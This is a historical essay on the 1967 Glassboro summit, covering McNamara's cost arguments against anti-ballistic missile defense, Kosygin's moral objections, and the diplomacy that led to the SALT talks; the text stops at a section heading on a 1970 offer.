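# The 1967 Glassboro summit and the Soviet acceptance of limits on missile defense

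## Missile defense in the 1960s and McNamara's case against it

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, argued there that defenses against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race, but Kosygin did not accept this. Yet in May 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defenses almost to nothing.

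Several explanations are possible for the later Soviet acceptance of limits on missile defense. McNamara's argument may eventually have persuaded Soviet leaders. Their defensive technology may have disappointed them, or they may have struck a bargain to stop an American program. It is also possible that their beliefs never changed much. The question bears somewhat on the current competition between the United States and China over advanced AI, because it is unclear whether either country could be persuaded to accept limits or how long that would take.

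The argument Kosygin heard developed in Washington over the previous winter, during a dispute about whether the United States should build its own missile defense.

### Missiles and the defenses against them

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can reach the other superpower. It carries its warhead above the atmosphere, and the warhead then coasts through space and falls back through the air onto its target. By 1967 the United States had about a thousand ICBMs, nearly all of them Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos. The Soviet force was smaller but was growing faster than American intelligence had expected. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, projected that it would reach roughly 720 to 810 missiles by mid-1968, including those on test ranges, and 800 to 1,100 by mid-1971. The top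 of that range would match the American force.

An ABM system combines radars, computers and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. The American design of the time, Nike-X, had two layers. Spartan, a long-range interceptor, would fly out more than 400 nautical miles and destroy warheads in space with the X-rays from its nuclear explosion. Sprint, a short-range missile, could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds and would intercept any warheads that got past Spartan.

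Sprint had to be so fast because of decoys, light objects that look like warheads on radar. In space a decoy travels alongside the real warhead, but air slows it down much more. A defender who waits until the attack is well inside the atmosphere can therefore tell many of the decoys from the warheads, but then has only seconds left to shoot. McNamara expected the contest between better decoys and better radars to go on indefinitely. He had other technical doubts. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere create regions that block radar, and an attacker could set off a few warheads early to create them. Programmers would also have to anticipate every turn of a battle that nobody could rehearse at full scale. His precedent was Nike-Zeus, which the Army had wanted to deploy in 1959 for $13 to $14 billion. McNamara wrote that if the government had built Nike-Zeus, it would have had to tear out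 most of the system almost before it worked.

Attackers could also use multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. McNamara projected that in mid-1976 the United States would have 6,931 warheads on 1,683 land- and sea-based missiles, while the Soviet Union, with about one warhead per missile, would have at most 1,608 warheads.

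The Soviet Union had meanwhile begun to build an ABM system around Moscow, the A-35, which McNamara expected to have 96 launchers by 1970–71. The Americans worried more about a second, much more widespread Soviet system, which they called Tallinn, because they could not tell whether it was meant to shoot down missiles or aircraft.

McNamara judged how much offensive force was enough by "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. Against the Soviet Union, he had in mind destroying 20 to 30 percent of the people and half of the industry. Declassifiers removed these figures from the official edition of the memorandum, but they appear in another copy of an earlier draft, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966).

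### Why the other side would add missiles

McNamara first assumed that Soviet planners had the same goal as American planners. If they too relied on assured destruction, they would judge their forces by the damage they could still do after an American first strike. He estimated that in 1976 such a retaliation would kill 80 million Americans. His Posture A, a defense of 25 cities, would reduce deaths to 15 million for an investment of $9.9 billion. Posture B, a heavier defense of 50 cities, would reduce them to 5 million for $19.4 billion.

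To an American these are lives saved. To a Soviet planner they are the loss of the deterrent, and McNamara thought that he would buy missiles until he had it back. McNamara assumed for illustration that the Soviet Union would add 200 mobile ICBMs against Posture A or 650 against Posture B. His estimates of American deaths, in millions, then look like this:

| | Soviet first strike, no added missiles | Soviet first strike, added missiles | Soviet retaliation, no added missiles | Soviet retaliation, added missiles |
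|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| Posture A | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Posture B | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

The figures cover only blast and fallout, and McNamara warned in a footnote that small changes in the attack or in the forces would change them considerably. He concluded that both governments would spend heavily without gaining any real security. The table supports this fairly well for Posture A but less clearly for Posture B, where a Soviet first strike kills 25 million fewer Americans than it would with no defense. McNamara did not consider that a meaningful reduction, but one could reasonably disagree.

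McNamara's most concrete evidence that the Soviet Union would react to an American missile defense was that the United States was already reacting to the Soviet one in the way he predicted. As a hedge against a full-scale Soviet ABM system, it had sped up the Poseidon submarine missile, ordered Minuteman III missiles with three MIRVs each, and spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other penetration aids. McNamara cited this response himself, but it is evidence of how the Soviet Union would react only if Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as he did.

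### A worked example

Suppose an attacker launches N warheads and the defender fires I interceptors, each aimed at a different warhead and each with probability k of destroying it. On average, N − kI warheads get through. The attacker can raise that average back to N by launching kI more warheads.

If N = 1,000, I = 500 and k = 0.6, the defense destroys 300 warheads and 700 get through. If the attacker then adds 300 warheads, the defense still destroys 300 and 1,000 get through, as many as before the defense existed.

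If an interceptor costs c and a warhead costs w, the defender spends cI on I interceptors and the attacker spends wkI on the kI warheads needed to offset them. The attacker therefore spends less whenever w is less than c/k. In the example, if warheads and interceptors cost the same, the defender spends 500 units and the attacker 300. The two sides spend the same amount when a warhead costs about 1.67 times as much as an interceptor. When it costs twice as much, the attacker spends more (600 units against 500).

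The cost of an interceptor has to include its share of the radars and the rest of the system. Posture A's 2,300 interceptors would have cost about $1 million each as missiles, but about $4.3 million each with the investment in the whole system included. If the attacker adds one perfect decoy for every warhead, half of the interceptors are wasted on decoys, the defense destroys only 150 warheads, and the attacker needs only 150 more, each with its own decoy. MIRVs lower the attacker's cost per warhead, w, because several warheads share one rocket.

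The model breaks down in at least three situations, and McNamara recognized two of them in his memorandum.

The formula does not work for a small attack. If 25 warheads face 100 interceptors, N − kI is minus 35. In practice the defender would fire four interceptors at each warhead. If the interceptors fail independently, each warhead's chance of surviving is 0.4 to the fourth power, or about 2.6 percent, so on average fewer than one of the 25 arrives. A poor country cannot quickly buy enough warheads to overcome such a defense. This was the argument for a light defense against China, which had not yet deployed an ICBM. McNamara estimated that a light system costing about $4 billion would cut American deaths from 5 million to none if China fired 25 missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million if it had 75.

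One warhead can ruin a city, but a country can still retaliate if only some of its missile silos survive. McNamara calculated that if the Soviet threat was larger than intelligence expected, 90 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack in 1974 without a defense and 280 would survive with one. Defending silos protects a country's ability to retaliate. It also leaves the opponent's cities as exposed as before and the opponent's own ability to retaliate intact, so it gives the opponent much less reason to add warheads.

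In the remaining case, interceptors are cheap. If c falls below kw, the defender can outspend the attacker in a race between two large powers, and the argument against missile defense has to rest on something other than money. McNamara's own estimates came closer to this case than his conclusion suggests. He estimated how much the Soviet Union would have to spend on mobile ICBMs to offset each dollar of American defense. The amount depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders considered enough to deter an attack. If they considered 22 million enough, they would have to spend $0.25 per American dollar. At 44 million they would have to spend $1, and at 66 million about $1.67.

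According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets would have to get back to a level of something like 80 million American deaths. At that level, defense cost less than offense, at least if the Soviet Union responded with mobile missiles. Soviet leaders had other options, such as more of the small and relatively cheap SS-11 missiles, but McNamara's cost table did not cover them. His case therefore depended on Soviet leaders being determined to keep their deterrent and able to afford it, rather than on offense being cheaper.

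### The Joint Chiefs' case

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, would not take this determination for granted. They met Johnson, McNamara and McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, in Austin, Texas, on December 6, 1966. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, recommended an immediate decision to defend 25 cities, at a cost of $10 billion over ten years.

Wheeler began by saying that the Soviet Union was deploying one ABM system around Moscow and perhaps another across the country, and was installing ICBMs at an accelerated rate. Nobody in Washington knew whether Soviet leaders wanted parity with the United States or superiority. Together, the new weapons could weaken American confidence that a retaliatory strike would get through and give Soviet leaders more freedom to pursue their aims by means short of war.

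Wheeler then turned to McNamara's central claim and said that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He argued that a large response would take resources from other things the Soviet government wanted. If Soviet designers turned to multiple warheads, each missile would deliver less total explosive power. Soviet planners would also be gravely uncertain about which targets they could still hit. The worked example helps show why this is a serious point. A planner who does not know whether k is 0.2 or 0.8 may be able to buy enough warheads to be sure of killing many people, but he cannot be sure of destroying any particular target, and a leader in a crisis might hesitate for that reason. Wheeler said that deterrence was a state of mind as well as a matter of technology.

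Going without a defense also had drawbacks. The United States would have no protection against a missile fired by accident. It would appear interested only in offense and unwilling to pay for the nuclear superiority that, in the Chiefs' view, had helped it through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It would also deny many of its own people a chance to survive, since Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. General Harold Johnson of the Army said that American casualties were the critical question and that the Soviet Union faced constraints on how it could respond.

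General John McConnell of the Air Force made perhaps the cleverest reply to McNamara's claim that the Soviet Union had wasted its money on defense. He said that even a poor Soviet defense had forced the United States to spend heavily to make sure its weapons would get through, so a better American defense might force the Soviet Union to do the same.

McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react. A fuller declassified copy of the record, *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), includes his reasoning. If the United States built the $10 billion system and struck first, and the Soviet Union had not built up its forces in response, 70 million Soviet citizens would die compared with 15 million Americans. McNamara argued that no Soviet government could accept this, and that two decades of escalation would follow, costing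 each country $31 to $40 billion and leaving neither better off. In response to McConnell's point, he said the United States had overreacted to the Soviet defenses and bought more than it needed. Later in the meeting, McConnell argued for a new ICBM by saying that $2.5 million spent on offense could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defense. McNamara replied that he and Vance had been making the same point about ABMs.

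McNamara's factual case was less secure than he made it sound, however. He cited an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate to show that the Soviet Union would have to respond to an American deployment, but the Office of the Historian has not been able to identify either document. According to an editorial note to Katzenbach's *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to the President’s Special Assistant*, McNamara asked other officials the next day how they thought Moscow would react to a light and a heavy deployment. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, wrote in a hasty paper, *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Hornig)*, that a key question was whether the Russians would believe the Americans were answering a large Soviet deployment or escalating on their own.

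Johnson asked more than once for a middle way. McNamara told him that about 40 percent of Congress would strongly favor an ABM system and 25 percent would oppose it, and that it was extremely hard to defend a policy that seemed to deny people protection. He offered a limited system as a fallback, to cover Minuteman silos and guard against China, an accidental launch and nuclear blackmail while the United States explored a freeze with Moscow. His December 2 draft had opposed deployment for any purpose, but the later draft recommended the limited system. The military facts had hardly changed in between, so politics probably had much to do with the change. Vance doubted that a defense could be limited to 25 cities, because every other city would want one too.

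### The science advisers

On January 4, 1967, Johnson brought the Chiefs together with his science adviser, Hornig, and the three former presidential science advisers James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, also attended. Johnson's aide Walt Rostow wrote the White House record, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). All five scientists opposed a heavy defense of cities. Kistiakowsky thought that it would end any hope of arms control agreements, and that China could get around even a light system by exploding a dirty bomb off the American coast. Wiesner saw no need for a defense against China because he thought ordinary deterrence could restrain it.

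Wiesner also went further than McNamara, saying that a nuclear war would kill more people if both sides deployed ABMs than if neither did. He argued that each side tends to overbuild when the other puts up a defense, citing the growth of the American bomber force in response to Soviet air defenses.

A cautious attacker with 1,000 warheads who faces 500 interceptors might assume that 90 percent of them will each destroy a warhead (k = 0.9), and add 450 warheads to compensate. If war comes and k turns out to be 0.3, the defense destroys 150 of the 1,450 warheads and 1,300 arrive, 300 more than if nobody had built a defense. More generally, casualties rise whenever the attacker plans for a better defense than the one he meets.

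McNamara's table does not show this effect, because it assumes that the defenses perform well, and American deaths stay somewhat below the figure for no defense. Whether Wiesner was right therefore depends on how far planners overshoot. His one historical example and McNamara's admission in Austin that the United States had overreacted lend him some support, but Rostow's record does not estimate the size of the effect. York made the claim more carefully. He said that Nike-X could increase casualties, and that the most one could say for it was that it might reduce them. It would save lives if it were the last move in the arms race, but York was certain that it would not be.

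The Chiefs repeated their recommendation, but some of their main evidence was now weaker, because McNamara reported new evidence from December that the Tallinn system was more probably a defense against aircraft than against missiles. There was more support for using a light system to gain leverage in negotiations. Killian, who disliked the system, conceded that a first step might help in talks with Moscow, and Hornig was inclined to back it if it would help. McNamara agreed that it might, but warned that an ABM program would be almost impossible to stop once started.

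McNamara also told the meeting that the Russians had an "irrational bias" toward defense, and that what they were building around Moscow came from an "almost theological desire" to protect the center of Russian life. This fit poorly with his forecast of the arms race, which assumed that Soviet planners would calculate the effect of an American defense on their deterrent and respond accordingly. Both could be true, since a government can be sentimental about its capital and still plan its missile forces rationally. But anyone who hoped to talk Soviet leaders out of missile defense with strategic arguments would have to contend with that sentiment.

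In his State of the Union address on January 10, Johnson resisted demands to match the Soviet deployment immediately and said he would wait while he sought a Soviet response on arms control, according to a press report of the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that they had no objection to exploring a missile freeze with the Soviet Union, but they still wanted a decision to deploy Nike-X at once.

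## What was said at Glassboro in June 1967

American officials had been asking the Soviet government about limits on missile defense since 1964. It replied in 1966 with a condition that the two sides had still not settled when Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro.

### The approaches of 1964 to 1967

Timerbaev's memoir of his years in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023), describes what seems to be the first American approach. On January 16, 1964, McNamara and William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, appealed to the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, for both countries to give up building ABM systems. Other Americans made similar appeals to Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, and to Soviet scholars who attended the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings where Soviet and Western scientists had discussed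 arms control since 1957.

The Soviets made their first approach more than two years later, on March 18, 1966, when Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether an agreement was possible. Soviet leaders were willing to explore limits on ABM systems, but only together with limits on offensive strategic weapons. Dobrynin took the idea to Foster, who was unenthusiastic.

Timerbaev does not explain why Moscow wanted a package, but one reason may be that a ban on defenses alone would have widened the American advantage. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and no defense, while its rival has 500 warheads and a defense that can destroy 300. If each fired everything at the other, 700 warheads would reach the weaker country and 500 would reach the stronger one. If defenses were banned, 1,000 would reach the weaker country, and the stronger one would still be hit by 500. The Soviet Union was in roughly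 the weaker country's position. It had fewer missiles than the United States and was the only one of the two building an ABM system, although the A-35 was far too small to stop 300 warheads.

In early 1967 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, asked for talks again, and this time Kosygin accepted in principle. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a 1968 summary of the summit's arms discussions, reports that Johnson reminded Kosygin of this at Glassboro. Kosygin does not seem to have denied it, but his government had not named a date for the talks.

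### The Soviet case for defense

Washington already had a good idea of what Kosygin thought about the proposal. In February 1967 he had discussed it in London with Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary George Brown. A British diplomat then let an American official take notes from the British record, and these notes make up the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). The senior official who passed them to the White House thought they gave the best and deepest insight so far into how Soviet leaders saw the ABM question.

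Brown asked the Soviet Union to consider a mutual halt "before things went too far." Kosygin said that he could not give a considered answer because his government had not made a final decision. He understood Johnson and McNamara to be asking why anyone should build anti-missile systems when offensive weapons were cheaper. He called this "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way."

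Kosygin also told Brown that he fully understood McNamara's main point, that one side's defenses stimulate the other to develop new offensive weapons, which suggests that his reaction was not simple incomprehension. He agreed that offense was cheaper too, saying that any child knew it. He conceded more than he needed to, since McNamara's own estimates did not always show offense to be cheaper.

Kosygin drew a different conclusion. If all countries could perfect their defenses, he said, nuclear war would be neutralized and mankind could live in peace. If they scrapped their ABM plans instead, the money would go into offensive weapons. Wilson answered that this would not happen in Britain, and Kosygin asked whether the British were trying to save the Americans money. Kosygin said he really wanted a program for renouncing all nuclear weapons. He imagined 50 or 100 countries coercing the rest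 into it, and warned that delay would make it harder. China, he said, had already stopped its housing program and cut its already low wages to pay for nuclear weapons.

Kosygin made the moral part of this case publicly during the same visit. He told a London press conference that an anti-missile system might cost more than an offensive one, but that its purpose was to save lives. Major General Nikolai Talensky had made a more strategic version of the case in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* in 1964. He argued that a state with an effective defense could rely mainly on its own efforts for its safety, whereas a state that relied on mutual deterrence also needed its enemy's goodwill.

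Aleksandr Shchukin, an academician and one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet ABM program, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times after the Foreign Ministry began to press for a policy on ABM limits. He asked Timerbaev, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defense.

The question is fair, since it is not obvious that a responsible leader who can protect his people should leave them exposed. The American Joint Chiefs had argued similarly in Austin.

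Kosygin's argument was about perfect defenses, but he had just accepted McNamara's point about how the other side responds to imperfect ones. He also told Wilson that a country that built ABM systems without developing its offensive weapons was concerned with defense. The Soviet Union did not meet this test, because it was also adding ICBMs.

Kosygin's point about money is harder to answer. McNamara predicted that ABM systems would lead to more offensive weapons, but Kosygin predicted that a ban on ABM systems would too, because it would free money for them. Both could be right, in which case a ban would achieve little without limits on offensive weapons. Kosygin did not draw this conclusion in London, but Dobrynin had taken this position with Foster a year earlier, and Kosygin took it himself at Glassboro.

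### June 23

The two governments arranged the summit in a hurry, and the White House announced it only on the evening of June 22. Kosygin had come to New York for a United Nations session on the Middle East after Israel defeated its Arab neighbors in the Six-Day War earlier that month. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, Johnson and Kosygin met privately three times in the college president's house, twice on June 23 and once on June 25. They also had lunch with their delegations on both days.

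On the first morning, Johnson asked Kosygin to assure him that Thompson would get to talk to Soviet representatives about controlling ABMs. Johnson wanted to announce this the same day, and said discussions would be a step in the right direction even if the two sides disagreed. Kosygin replied that ABMs were not the root of the world's tensions. He put much more of the blame on offensive weapons, which he said had developed beyond reason. Johnson said he had brought McNamara, and that McNamara was anxious to meet with Soviet military representatives.

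At lunch Johnson asked McNamara to explain the American view. McNamara urged that the two countries limit both offensive and defensive nuclear arms. Kosygin asked what mankind could hope to gain from an agreement that stopped ABM systems and let the development of other weapons continue. He said he would agree with McNamara if McNamara would consider "the entire complex of the arms race." McNamara repeated that he meant both kinds of weapon and suggested that Thompson and Dobrynin explore the subject further.

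The two men had therefore agreed, at least on paper, about what the talks should cover, but Kosygin did not behave as if they had. He repeated a complaint about a recent speech by McNamara, from which he had concluded that the United States favored a "commercial approach" to the problem. In the afternoon Johnson told him that he had misunderstood McNamara and that the American proposal covered offensive weapons too. Kosygin answered that he was still shocked by McNamara's statement in the speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson suggested that Kosygin or his representatives continue the dialogue with McNamara, saying they could benefit from it.

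Kosygin had some reason to suspect that the Americans mainly wanted to stop ABMs. Their early approaches had been about ABMs alone, Foster had been cool to the package, and Johnson had opened that morning by talking about ABMs. McNamara's later account of the lunch also supports this suspicion. He gave it on March 28, 1986, in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), a documentary series by the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

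McNamara recalled telling Kosygin that the United States sized its offensive force for assured destruction. He said that if the Soviet Union went on deploying its ABM system, the United States should not build one in response and would instead add offensive weapons until enough could get through. To avoid this, he proposed that the two countries agree that day to hold talks on a treaty prohibiting ABM systems. He said he hoped a treaty limiting offensive systems would follow.

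If McNamara said this, he was asking Kosygin to stop the program in which the Soviet Union led and wait for limits on the weapons in which the United States led. He would also have been telling Kosygin that the United States would build more missiles if he refused, which Kosygin could easily have taken as a threat. In Read's summary, however, McNamara asks for both kinds of limit together. The summary probably draws on the memoranda of the American interpreter, William Krimer, so it deserves more trust on this point than a recollection from 1986. But Kosygin's reaction is easier to understand if McNamara did ask for ABM limits first.

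### June 25

The leaders spent the next day apart, and Kosygin visited Niagara Falls. When they met again for lunch on June 25, he mentioned that he had to go home and present a three-year budget plan, and that people kept coming to him for money he could not give them. Johnson saw a chance to press for talks. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that his administration had tripled spending on health and education from $8 billion to $24 billion, and that he wanted to explore ways for both countries to cut their military budgets. He said he had asked for talks through Thompson three months earlier and the Soviet government had said it was willing, but he had heard nothing more. He asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives.

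Kosygin said his government was interested in reducing military spending, but that this depended on relations with the United States. He asked how the Americans could spend less while they were putting more than $20 billion into the Vietnam War. He thought any discussion of cuts would be academic as long as the war continued. Johnson replied that the Soviet Union could help by reducing its military supplies to North Vietnam.

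Johnson then scaled back his request, saying that an ABM agreement could at least keep military budgets from rising. He said he had held off authorizing a full American system to leave room for talks, and asked again when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected that the American proposals appeared to cover only defensive systems, although McNamara and Johnson had both told him otherwise two days earlier. Johnson repeated that they covered offensive systems too.

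Kosygin offered to come back from Moscow with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament. But he saw no real possibilities while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, and he returned to Israeli withdrawal for the rest of the meal. He had already pressed the issue on June 23, when he spoke of fighting "with their bare hands, if necessary," according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. Johnson had answered that if anyone fought, he hoped it would be with fists and not guns.

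After lunch, in their last private meeting, Johnson asked Kosygin to name a time and a place for talks. Kosygin remarked that Johnson had brought up the subject of arms first. He himself thought the two governments should first discuss the Middle East and Vietnam, because both directly affected the arms question.

Kosygin probably meant this, at least as far as appearances went. *Foreign Relations*, Time's cover story on the summit, explains that he refused to go to Washington because he did not want the Arab governments to see him as a supplicant. An arms agreement two weeks after their defeat would probably not have pleased them. But peace in Vietnam cannot have been a firm condition for arms talks, because Moscow agreed to them in July 1968, while the war was still going on.

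### "Defense is moral"

Later memoirs and histories often reduce Kosygin's answer to McNamara to the slogan that defense is moral and offense is immoral. The slogan seems to come from McNamara. In the 1986 interview, he said that Kosygin "absolutely exploded" at the lunch, flushed, pounded the table, could barely talk, and said, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!" McNamara may have told the story before, but he gave this version almost nineteen years after the lunch.

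Read's summary contains no such remark. The summary's account of June 25 follows the full memorandum closely, often word for word. If Read summarized the June 23 record in the same way, he would probably have included such a striking remark if he had found it there. He may still have omitted an outburst at lunch, because his colleagues apparently wanted to know what Kosygin had agreed to about arms talks. Interpreters and diplomats may also leave a premier's temper out of an official record.

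The summary is not entirely accurate either. In its account of June 23, Kosygin complains about a plan that would let both sides go on developing "defensive" weapons, but he must have meant offensive ones. In its account of June 25, he objects to talks about "weapons systems only," where the full memorandum has "defensive systems only."

McNamara's memory also calls for caution. He recalled a small table with perhaps twelve people, but the participants listed for the June 25 lunch add up to 21. In the same interview he put the death of Lord Mountbatten, the former British defense chief, in late 1978, but Mountbatten died in August 1979. The story may also have become neater over the years because McNamara used its slogan to argue against missile defense. By 1986 the United States was pursuing its Strategic Defense Initiative, a large program of research on such defenses. McNamara followed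 the story by saying that the Americans were now the ones making Kosygin's argument, and that they were as wrong as he had been.

*Time* published a much calmer account soon after the summit. McNamara explained the advantages of a mutual freeze on ABMs, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the Soviet Union needed a defense against American missiles. Gromyko and Kosygin may both have replied, and the officials who briefed reporters had good reason not to mention any anger on Kosygin's part.

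Kosygin certainly held the view that McNamara attributed to him. The London notes record it at length, and Read's summary describes him as still shocked on the afternoon of June 23. Timerbaev also sums up the Soviet leadership's position as "defense is good, offense is evil," but this is his own paraphrase, and he wrote it long after McNamara had told the story. One can therefore reasonably cite Kosygin for the idea, but McNamara is the only source for the exact words and the pounding on the table.

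McNamara almost certainly gave his talk to Kosygin at lunch on June 23, the date given by both Read and *Time*. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) places it at the June 25 lunch, in a photograph caption that describes "a bemused Kosygin." The photograph may well be from that lunch, but the full memorandum of it lists McNamara among those present and records no talk by him. McNamara also remembered that the lunch at which he spoke followed a morning session. There was no morning session on June 25, because the Soviet delegation arrived at 1:31 p.m. and sat down to eat at 1:50.

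### Why Kosygin did not agree

Thompson tried to find out from Dobrynin what had gone wrong. He reported their conversation to Secretary of State Dean Rusk in a letter of August 4, 1967, which the National Security Archive has published. Thompson said he was surprised that Kosygin still thought the Americans wanted to limit only ABMs. He assured Dobrynin that the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage. He wondered whether the real issue was China, and whether Soviet leaders believed Washington wanted to deny them a defense against a Chinese attack. Thompson thought the two countries were in the same position on this. Dobrynin agreed, but said there had probably been some misunderstanding.

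Dobrynin, speaking personally and asking Thompson not to quote him, then said that Johnson had made a mistake in having McNamara speak in front of so many people. He said the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two of them talked privately. Thompson added that the lunch had broken up before McNamara could finish.

The setting may explain why the talk went badly, but probably not why Kosygin rejected the argument. He had heard its main point from Brown in February, said he understood it, and rejected it then too. A private conversation might have made it easier for him to make some concessions, since at Glassboro he was speaking in front of his own delegation, which on June 25 included Gromyko and a KGB general. Dobrynin also had good reason to blame the setting, because doing so let him keep the subject open without criticizing Kosygin or McNamara.

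Dobrynin's other remark seems more important. He indicated there had been a long debate on the question inside the Soviet government. He said a diplomat found it very difficult to hold his own in this debate because opponents of an agreement could raise all kinds of technical arguments that he could not dispute. Thompson was sure Dobrynin meant the military.

Dobrynin described the same handicap many years later at a conference of former American and Soviet officials, transcribed in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994). He said that the General Staff discussed nuclear options but Foreign Ministry officials did not, and that he and his colleagues knew about nuclear war only from American sources. He had no elaborate theory of deterrence to offer in reply to McNamara's, and when Americans explained theirs, he was not always sure whether they were serious or trying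 to impress him. He was speaking with some humor and mostly about the 1970s, but his account fits what he had told Thompson in 1967.

Kosygin also probably lacked the authority to agree to much. According to *Time*, he ranked second to Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party, in a collective leadership that made decisions slowly. He apparently had permission to see Johnson only in New York and had to exchange cables with the Kremlin before he could travel to Glassboro. His delegation was not equipped to negotiate limits on weapons either. The Soviet participants on June 25 were diplomats, personal assistants and the KGB general, with nobody identified as coming from the Defense Ministry, which may be why Kosygin talked about returning with experts.

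Johnson had asked only for a date, however, and Kosygin had already accepted talks in principle. Vietnam and the Middle East gave Kosygin a reason not to set one, but Soviet leaders may not have known what they would say at such talks. Kosygin had told the British in February that there was no final Soviet decision on ABMs, and Dobrynin's account in August suggests that the government had still not made one. Dobrynin told Thompson that he would take the question up with Kosygin toward the end of the month.

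## From refusal to treaty, 1967 to 1972

Kosygin had still not named a date for talks when McNamara announced, on September 18, 1967, that the United States would build Sentinel, a light ABM system meant to stop a future Chinese attack. Johnson kept pressing him by letter, and in June 1968 Kosygin replied that he hoped for a more concrete exchange of views soon. On July 1, at the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Johnson announced that the two governments would discuss limits on offensive and defensive systems together, which had been Moscow's position since 1966. NTI, an American nonproliferation organization, describes this in its history of the ABM Treaty as American acceptance of a Soviet counterproposal.

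### Sixteen months of delay

Officials were also planning a visit by Johnson to the Soviet Union, which they meant to announce on August 21. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and Johnson called off the announcement.

The documents listed in the State Department's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968* show that Johnson did not give up on the talks. Thompson expected Soviet leaders to ask whether Washington was ready to go ahead, so he saw Johnson on September 5, shortly before returning to Moscow. He talked to Dobrynin the next day, and on September 16 Rostow handed Dobrynin a written American message. But no talks began before Johnson left office.

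On January 20, 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president, the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss strategic arms, according to the magazine Russian Life (2007). Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, explains that Washington then waited because Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to link arms control to Soviet cooperation over Vietnam and the Middle East. At Glassboro, Kosygin had given the same two conflicts as reasons for not setting a date.

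In June 1969 the Americans suggested a date, but the Soviets did not settle on one until October, when Dobrynin handed Nixon an announcement proposing November 17 in Helsinki. According to the State Department record, Nixon asked why the talks could not be in Vienna. Dobrynin replied that Secretary of State William Rogers's only objection to Helsinki had been to tell Gromyko "to hell with 'Sinki," and that Rogers had himself mentioned the city in June.

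The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened there on November 17, and the first session lasted until December 22. Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. Tal writes in *SALT Begins* that the two agreed at their first meeting to keep the sessions classified and to hold no press briefings. This secrecy became important to the White House a few months later.

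### Semenov's remarks on defense

The delegates spent the first session explaining how they thought about nuclear forces, without committing to proposals. Semenov expressed concern about the American ABM program and worried that ABM systems were destabilizing. This was much closer to McNamara's argument at Glassboro than to Kosygin's reply.

Semenov also told Smith that the Soviets, after scolding McNamara for years in their press, had come to have a very high regard for him. Smith repeated this to Dobrynin over lunch in early 1970, in a conversation that the State Department has published, and Dobrynin agreed that history might well see it that way. The compliment is limited evidence of Soviet opinion, because Semenov was a diplomat getting to know his opposite number, and Smith repeated it to suggest that Moscow might one day think better of Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense.

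Kissinger reported to Nixon on the Soviet statements in a memorandum of January 22, 1970. He noted Semenov's worries but concluded that the Soviets most likely preferred "a limited system capable of providing protection against third country attacks." Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." In *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*, a State Department briefing paper from the day before, Spiers (1970) also thought it unlikely that Moscow would dismantle its ABM system or do without a defense against China.

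Burr believes that Kissinger missed a real change, because Soviet leaders were retreating from an interest in missile defense that dated from the 1940s and 1950s. That change is easier to see in hindsight. In January 1970 Kissinger had only a few weeks of general remarks to go on, and the Soviet Union was still building an ABM system around Moscow. He was also partly right, since Soviet negotiators insisted to the end on keeping a limited system. Neither he nor Nixon foresaw how small a system the Soviets would settle for.

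Nixon held to his interpretation for some time. In June Kissinger sent him an account of a talk with Dobrynin and wrote that the Soviets defined a limited agreement as one "limiting ABMs to defense against third country attacks." Nixon underlined this and wrote "very significant! China" beside it, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

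### The capital-only offer of April 1970

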